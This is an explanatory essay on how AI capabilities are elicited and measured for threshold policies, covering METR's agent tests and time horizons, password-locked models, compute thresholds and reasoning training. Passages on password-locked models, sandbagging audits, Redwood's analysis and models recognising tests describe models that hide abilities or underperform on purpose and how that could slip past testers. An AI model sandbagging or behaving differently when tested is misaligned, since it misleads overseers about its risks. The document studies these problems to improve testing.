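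METR tested its agents on 195 tasks of moderate difficulty. In some, the agent had to repair a faulty server, build a small web service or copy the workings of a simple online game. In others, it had to answer hard science questions with web access or make estimates without it. Questions and reasoning problems made up about three-fifths of the total weight. METR hadn't used any of the tasks while developing the agents, and it gave each agent a budget at least ten times larger than an efficient solution would need.

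METR first kept the scaffold the same and changed the model. GPT-4 with only pretraining, given an example of agent behavior in its prompt, succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after several rounds of post-training, succeeded at 30%. This improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, the previous generation, with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

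METR then kept the June 2023 model but adopted OpenAI's tool-calling format, rewrote the prompts, and added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of such actions, picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%.

The further rise wasn't statistically significant. Each of the two figures has a margin of error of six points, so if the errors are independent, the real improvement could be anything from about zero to about 16 points. METR's techniques therefore probably added less than OpenAI's post-training had, but they could have added nearly two-thirds as much.

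### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In their 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues found large gains from almost every technique, while METR got only a small gain after considerable effort. Different starting points explain most of the disagreement. Many of the techniques in the review start from a model with little or no training beyond pretraining, and the review counts training to follow instructions as one of the gains. METR began its own improvements after OpenAI had already done that training. When METR compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, which is where much of the review starts, it also found a large effect.

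The two sets of results can be compared, very roughly, as equivalent increases in training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. In METR's tests, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the success rate about as much as OpenAI's post-training did, so the post-training would be equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. If success rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, METR's extra eight points are equivalent to about 2 times the compute, and the upper end of the range, 16 points, to a little over 4 times. The compute figures for both models are outside estimates, so these numbers show only the order of magnitude.

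The timing of a test therefore matters a great deal for a testing policy. A developer that tested GPT-4 straight after pretraining would have recorded a score of 5%, which OpenAI raised to 30% within months. METR recommended training a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It tentatively believes that raising a model's abilities dramatically isn't easy after competent post-training.

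METR claimed no more than this, and said it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The tasks had little to do with dangerous abilities, where OpenAI had probably done less training and easy gains might still exist. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed one type of training and gave no access to the parameters. There were also errors in the other direction. METR had chosen some tasks because agents at the time could sometimes do them, which probably exaggerates the differences between agents, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model.

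Another METR result bears on the argument over scaffolds in the comments on Alfour's post. Versions of two openly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. A bad scaffold seems to lower performance more easily than a good one raises it. If so, a developer can learn very little from a careless tester's low score, while two careful teams should get fairly similar results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) later found that the companies' specialised scaffolds did no better than METR's standard ones.

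In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they used up their budget, so longer runs would probably have changed little. But in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a 2026 post, Joel Becker argues that recent models could make good use of a far larger budget. One example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, at a labour cost of hundreds of dollars, but agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt. Becker thinks that recent models would do much better with a comparable budget and might solve nearly all of the problems. His prediction is untested, but any team with a few thousand dollars could check it.

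### Hiding an ability to see whether testers can find it

METR's staff couldn't tell how close they had come to GPT-4's real limit, because nobody knew where the limit was. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by building models with a hidden ability they had put there themselves. Krueger, a coauthor, later questioned in the discussion of Alfour's post whether anyone can bound the gap.

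The researchers trained each model on two sets of examples, so that it learned to answer as a strong model would when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Someone without the password would see only the weak performance and might conclude that the model could do no better. The researchers could measure the model's full ability by entering the password. They then tried to recover that ability without the password and compared the result with their measurement.

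Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the broad test MMLU, and explaining why code was wrong. The first recovery method was fine-tuning the locked model on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers.

Recovering the hidden performance took few demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, a single one often recovered most of it. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a long one. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one kind of task could unlock another, even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for testers, who usually have far more good answers to harmless questions than to dangerous ones.

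Recovery failed, or stopped well short of the ceiling, in several cases:

- **Weak demonstrations.** When the answers came from an older and weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own ceiling, and more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude when testing it for dangerous abilities, which weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from those tests.
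- **Demonstrations that the model couldn't imitate well.** In explaining faulty code, a large gap remained even after training on good reference answers. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to copy closed nearly all of it, but a real tester wouldn't have those.
- **A poor starting point for reinforcement learning.** Without demonstrations, the researchers had the model write many answers, trained it on the best and repeated the process. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining faults, but it did worse in mathematics, where the weak answers were so bad that there was little to reward. With a model that produced random text, it recovered nothing.

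The last failure is a problem for threshold policies because a score near zero is the result developers find most reassuring, but it also leaves reinforcement learning with the fewest successes to reinforce. A tester who has neither good demonstrations nor occasional successes can't easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or has it but didn't show it.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only superficially, so an ability hidden by it might be unusually easy to recover. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the password included from the start. Recovering the ability took two to four times as much data as in models locked after training, but still not much.

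They also warned that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to find. A locked model has learned one simple switch and was specially trained in the skill it hides, so a small push may be enough to bring the skill out. GPT-3, by contrast, had no special training in writing out its working. They therefore thought their results were less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate concealment. The experiment also covers only abilities that some prompt could have brought out, so it does not estimate what tools, scaffolds or extended further training might add, all of which count towards latent capability.

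### Telling a hidden ability from a new one

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have drawn out an existing ability or taught a new one. The earlier score underestimated the model only in the first case. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical to a tester who compares only how models behave before training. The two should differ in how much the model has to learn from the training data.

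In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers limited how much a model could learn by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These are tiny numbers for a model with billions of parameters, so the training could hardly have added a new skill.

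*Bits That Count*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, measures this by calculating how many bits of generally useful information a model picks up from its training examples. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a comparable new one, and a few bits from a single example were sometimes enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance.

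If the score rises sharply after a handful of examples, the ability was probably already there, and so was the risk that someone with very little money would find it. If the score rises slowly over thousands of examples, the model is more likely to be learning something new. The method can't discover skills that nobody has thought of, because testers need to suspect a particular ability and have good examples of it.

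### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also score badly because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers a mix of honest models and models that other researchers had built to underperform. The testers couldn't reliably tell them apart. But training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored all the underperforming models to their full ability, while better prompts were an unreliable way to do so.

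The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This is a minor problem for a developer applying a threshold, since the decision depends on how well the model can do, not on why it did badly before. The training worked only when the demonstration came from the test task. Training on other tasks, where the models weren't holding back, didn't work, so testers can't count on the broad generalization across tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues had seen. Taylor and colleagues also cautioned that models built to underperform may be easier to restore than a model that came to underperform on its own.

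According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and can choose to behave better. METR raised this as a difficulty in studying what models are inclined to do, rather than what they are able to do. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse on it, but testers now have one less reason to assume that it couldn't do so deliberately.

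### When elicitation can bound risk

A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do, but threshold policies need an upper limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what must be true for good elicitation to provide one. Redwood also employed the two lead researchers on the password-locked models.

Testers have to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists trying to misuse a model and be more skilled than them, but it wouldn't be a match for a large state. Testers also need at least as much access to the model. In 2024, METR could stand in for an OpenAI customer, but not for someone who had stolen GPT-4 and could train it freely.

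The situation also has to stay fixed, since no team can anticipate everything researchers will discover later. Redwood proposes treating the future as a series of short periods and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

Then the testers have to deal with anything that might make the model do worse in the test than in use. The model may be sandbagging, it may have an aversion to harmful tasks left over from safety training, or it may copy how a person would approach a problem when it has a better way of its own. Testers can argue that such behaviour is unlikely, or they can train the model out of it. Redwood expects training to remove a general aversion fairly easily, because it would show up in many tasks. A model that held back on only a few important tasks would be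 harder to correct. If testers train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five, the training may not include the important task on which the model holds back.

When the post was published, Redwood could still argue that targeted sandbagging was unlikely because models seemed barely capable of the reasoning it requires. That argument is weaker now that models usually recognise tests, so testers have to rely more on training to counter sandbagging.

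Training has to penalise underperformance to remove it, which requires some way to tell a model's best work from its second best. This is often easy for code with automatic checks. If training relies on human demonstrations, the demonstrators have to be as good at the task as the model, and if it relies on human grading, the graders have to recognise excellent work. Redwood notes that people can make up for some lack of ability by taking more time, for instance by spending a week on work that an agent does in five minutes.

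Even so, a person's way of doing a task may not be the best way for a model. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to work like the experts might do worse than one that found its own approach. The results with Llama 7B suggest that a tester could mistake such a failure for the model's limit. The locked models improved on their teacher and then levelled off, although the password would still have produced much better answers.

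## METR's time horizons: the case that progress is smooth and visible

Testing whether progress is gradual requires measuring many models on one scale over several years. The best-known record of this kind is METR's series of time horizons, which runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to the public models of late 2026. It is also the strongest evidence that AI progress is smooth and can be observed through tests.

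Ordinary benchmarks are poor at tracking long-term progress because each covers a narrow range of difficulty. Old models fail nearly every task on a test, and new ones soon solve nearly every task, after which the test can't show further progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to put both GPT-2 and the models of 2025 on one scale, so they measured tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

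### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that take people very different amounts of time. Its 2025 suite had 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

Professionals with about five years' experience on average are then timed doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that suits numbers differing by large factors. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

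Next, each AI agent tries every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

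Suppose an agent succeeds at 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of 1-hour tasks, 35% of 4-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by about 45%. Its success rate falls to 80% at about 24 minutes and to 50% at 2 hours, which is one doubling above 1 hour and one below 4 hours. These lengths are its 80% and 50% time horizons. The scores are invented, but the slope is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

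A model with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for thresholds because a model may be able to do a dangerous task every time, even if the task is well above its horizon.

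### The trend since 2019

GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR revised the suite, enlarged it to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of the more recent models.

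| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| January 2026 revision, with older estimates for models before 2023 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 report | Current rate | About 110 days (3.6 months) |

The November figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate the longest time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

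METR trusts the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the present pace. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

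### Steady growth and a rising rate

Exponential growth at a fixed rate is easy to plan for, even if the rate is high, but the rate in this series has changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached 8 hours by November 2026 and 27 hours near the end of 2027. They reached 27 hours at least a year early, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed by then. The curve was smooth and public the whole time, but someone who extrapolated from the seven-month doubling would still have prepared too late.

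The 2025 paper had already reported that o3 lay above the long-run trend line by more than chance would explain, and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

Part of the acceleration might come from measuring progress by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was near the start of this range in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, so a steady rise in ability would have looked like a burst of progress over the next year or two. But progress didn't slow once models had passed 30 minutes. Time horizons rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5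 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months, so most of the acceleration looks real.

The evidence is mixed on whether the rate is still rising. The November report's figure of 3.6 months is no faster than the January estimate for models since 2024. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a further rise. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities inside the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can't check the estimate that bears most directly on the future rate.

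The past trend can't settle the matter either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the time-horizon data. The models fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

The disagreement matters more for policies that cover a longer period. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, two doublings take 6.8 months instead of 7.2, and ten take 23 months instead of 36. A developer whose alarm is set two doublings below its threshold would therefore lose little time to gradual acceleration after the alarm. It would lose much more by relying on an outdated doubling time, because a buffer that lasts 14 months at a seven-month doubling time now lasts about seven. A legislature writing rules for the next three years needs to know whether the rate will keep rising, but nobody can say.

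New models also arrive one at a time, so a developer sees even a perfectly regular trend in steps. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours, more than double its predecessor's five. That jump led Cotra to write in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Eight months later, METR's highest figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast.

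### Why the measurements are getting worse

Estimating a model's 50% time horizon from a fitted curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the horizon falls among the longest tasks or beyond them, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures.

METR has few long tasks. Its January 2026 suite had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR said soon afterwards that even this enlarged suite was nearly saturated. It estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, so the uncertainty about one model was wider than a two-doubling safety buffer. Small choices in the analysis also matter more at long horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent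 models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small samples had caused odd results before. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, a range with only six samples, most of them cybersecurity contests.

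Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the November report. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, so human performance is no longer much of a ceiling to measure against. Work that requires judgement still separates models from people, but it is slow and costly to score. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results are from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

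When a test saturates, a developer first loses any way to show that its model is still below a threshold.

### How much of the trend depends on elicitation

Every horizon measures observed capability. METR tries each model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold, fixes obvious faults and runs the full suite. If this process understated every model's horizon by the same proportion, the estimated doubling time would still be right, but it would be distorted if that proportion changed over time.

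In February 2026, METR published a check on one part of this, the scaffold. METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are fairly plain. In ReAct, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, have far more elaborate prompts, and each company has tuned its product to its own models. A METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

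Claude Code was not clearly better than ReAct, nor was Codex clearly better than Triframe. When the researcher redrew the data at random many times and recalculated the horizons, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) barely changed the preliminary result.

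Codex and Claude Code may have underperformed because they are built for a user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, though no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers. The researcher thought that minor changes could make both products moderately better, and doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 meant for Codex, would more than double the horizon.

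A factor of two is almost invisible on a chart that runs from two seconds to 27 hours, but it equals 3.6 months of progress at the present pace and half of a two-doubling buffer. Although the comparison is good evidence that scaffolds didn't create the trend, it can't rule out a gap large enough to matter to a developer close to its threshold.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar pattern with three other scaffolds. The same model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the number of tokens it used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A poor scaffold may therefore do more to hide how few tokens a model needs to solve a task than to hide whether it can solve it.

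None of these tests changed the models themselves. METR measures public models as companies release them, so the trend includes improvements in post-training. Some of the growth may therefore come from a narrowing gap between what models can do and what they demonstrate. Kwa and colleagues treat their figures as reasonable lower bounds.

Most critics argue that the horizons are too long. The testers in METR's suite come to each task without background knowledge. On a small set of METR's own code repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models also do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, although their scores on these rose about as fast as on tidier ones.

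Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. Some of the difference may come from how Naam converted scores on a broader index into benchmark estimates. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warnings, and it is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work. It is weaker reassurance about thresholds, because low success in everyday work may be partly a failure of elicitation.

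METR had warned in January that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, so a model's time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how close it is to a biological threshold.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

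Progress on software tasks in general can follow a smooth curve even if models improve suddenly on particular tasks, as GPT-3 did on three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Some of its examples are prompting methods, such as worked solutions, that help only models above a certain size.

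Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. Larger tests also showed that small models scored slightly above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice pick. The team also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

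Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility in their paper but thought it was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

The arithmetic behind the reply is simple. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake is fatal, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. In this table, each model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one above it:

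| Success per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 78% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 98.75% | 88% | 53% | 55 steps |

If each model made 100 attempts at the 50-step task, the first would probably have no successes, the second none or one, and the other three about 8, 28 and 53, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. In the last column, the same five models improve at a constant rate, with the length they can manage roughly doubling from one model to the next. A time horizon is in effect the kind of metric Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, which is partly why METR's curve is so smooth.

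Real agents are less brittle than this because they notice mistakes and recover, and they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed GPT-4 runs and found that 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs for the later model o1. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a version of the same idea in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizons, so the rule is only approximate.

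A better metric removes the surprise for testers but doesn't change what the model can do. If an attack has 50 steps and the attacker can't do any of them without the model, the 50-step column describes the danger. The danger is greater if the attacker can easily retry after a failure, because a model that succeeds 7.7% of the time has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Such an attacker could succeed before the 50% horizon reaches the length of the task.

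Testers also need to have the smooth measure before the jump, which means knowing which steps the dangerous task involves and having scored earlier models on them. They can do this for a known kind of cyberattack, but they can't for an ability nobody has thought of. A gradual curve is also little help if the models on it are far apart. If one new model cuts mistakes per step from 10% to 2.5%, the score on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 28%. The horizon doubles twice in a single release, which is enough to use up a two-doubling buffer.

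## Reasoning models and thresholds set by training compute or pretraining loss

Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, including the tester's skill at writing prompts. Some rules and proposals therefore rely on measures that don't, such as how much computing power a developer used for training or how well the model predicts text at the end of pretraining. But a developer can make a model much more capable while barely changing either measure, as the leading companies did in 2024 and 2025.

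### How existing base models became reasoning models

Pretraining produces a base model. Developers turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that has to pass tests. The model writes several long attempts at each problem, and the program grades them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the method in January 2025. In simplified form, attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the strength of the adjustment depends on how that reward compares with the rest of the group:

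Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight attempts are right, those two get a weight of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek trained an existing base model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer solutions, so part of the gain came from extra running time that it could not use effectively before.

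OpenAI had reported a similar jump four months earlier. GPT-4o solved 12% of the same competition's problems and o1 solved 74%, or 83% with a vote among 64 attempts. The next model in the series, o3, had a time horizon of 110 minutes in METR's tests, compared with about nine minutes for GPT-4o. That is more than three and a half doublings in eleven months, well over a two-doubling safety buffer.

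Reasoning training was cheap at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the roughly tenfold gain from this training with the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could reach the same overall performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

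This looks like a clear example of a gap closing. GPT-4o's base model could evidently support much better mathematics than GPT-4o showed, but testers in May 2024 had no public method to discover this. Whether the ability was already latent is debatable, because OpenAI could supply the training within months and an outside tester couldn't.

Later scores fit this picture less well. If reasoning training had released a fixed stock of hidden ability, scores should have jumped and then returned to their old rate of growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reported that the index's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed at about the new level. The 2024 break was confined to OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's models had a similar break in late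 2025. So either the stock of hidden ability was very large, or further training keeps adding to what the models can do.

On this reading, the recent speed-up at Anthropic may be the reasoning speed-up arriving late, and not mainly the result of AI helping with research, as METR's assessment of the company concluded. The difference matters for warning time because a developer can plan around a one-time increase in the rate of progress, while AI-assisted research could keep raising the rate.

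The gains also seem to be concentrated in the kinds of tasks that models were trained on. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If that is right, there may still be a gap on tasks that developers haven't yet had a reason to train for.

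### Whether the training draws out ability or creates it

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training extracts useful behaviour already in the base model. It compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then often gains more from months of work on aerodynamics than from one chassis to the next. One piece of evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems did far better than earlier attempts that used up to 14.3 million worked answers.

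The best-known test of this idea is a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

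The trained models did much better than the base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training made models better at picking out good solutions but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

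An invented example with ten problems shows how the lines can cross. The base model has a 5% chance on every problem. Training raises the chance to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

One reply is that a high pass@k can come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by reading solutions to some of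 the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning in most cases, but their sample was small.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Researchers at Nvidia (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, which is hard to explain if training only extracts abilities the model already has. However, the starting model was very small and had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers.

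These results are compatible if short training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has and long training can also build on them. Interconnects acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Nobody outside the companies can run these comparisons on the base models behind o1 or o3.

If reinforcement learning only draws out ability that a base model already has, developers can estimate the gain before training by sampling the base model several hundred times per problem, which gives a rough ceiling on what the training will produce. That ceiling is too low if the training creates new ability. The experiments support using it to forecast the results of a modest training run, but not to rule out higher performance after a large one.

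How much a user gets from a model also depends on whether they can check its answers. In the invented example, a user who can check reliably, such as by running an exploit to see whether it works, gets more from the base model at 128 attempts than from the trained one, but a user who has to act on the first answer gets almost nothing from the base model. A single-attempt test of a base model would reassure a developer about both users, even though the one who can check answers could get more from the model than the test shows.

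### What compute thresholds count

The EU AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses one to define a "frontier model."

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What crossing it triggers | Notice to the European Commission, and duties to test the model and reduce its risks | A public report when the developer releases the model, and a published safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
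| Compute included | Pretraining, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning before release | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

Both totals include reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, even though some improve a model far more than others. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and spends another 1% on reasoning training. The total is 9.09 × 10²⁵, which is still below California's threshold. By Epoch AI's rough estimate of a tenfold gain, the model may perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations but no reasoning training.

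Both totals also leave out the computing done when users run the model, which is when a reasoning model does much of its reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that laws then in preparation largely assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time.

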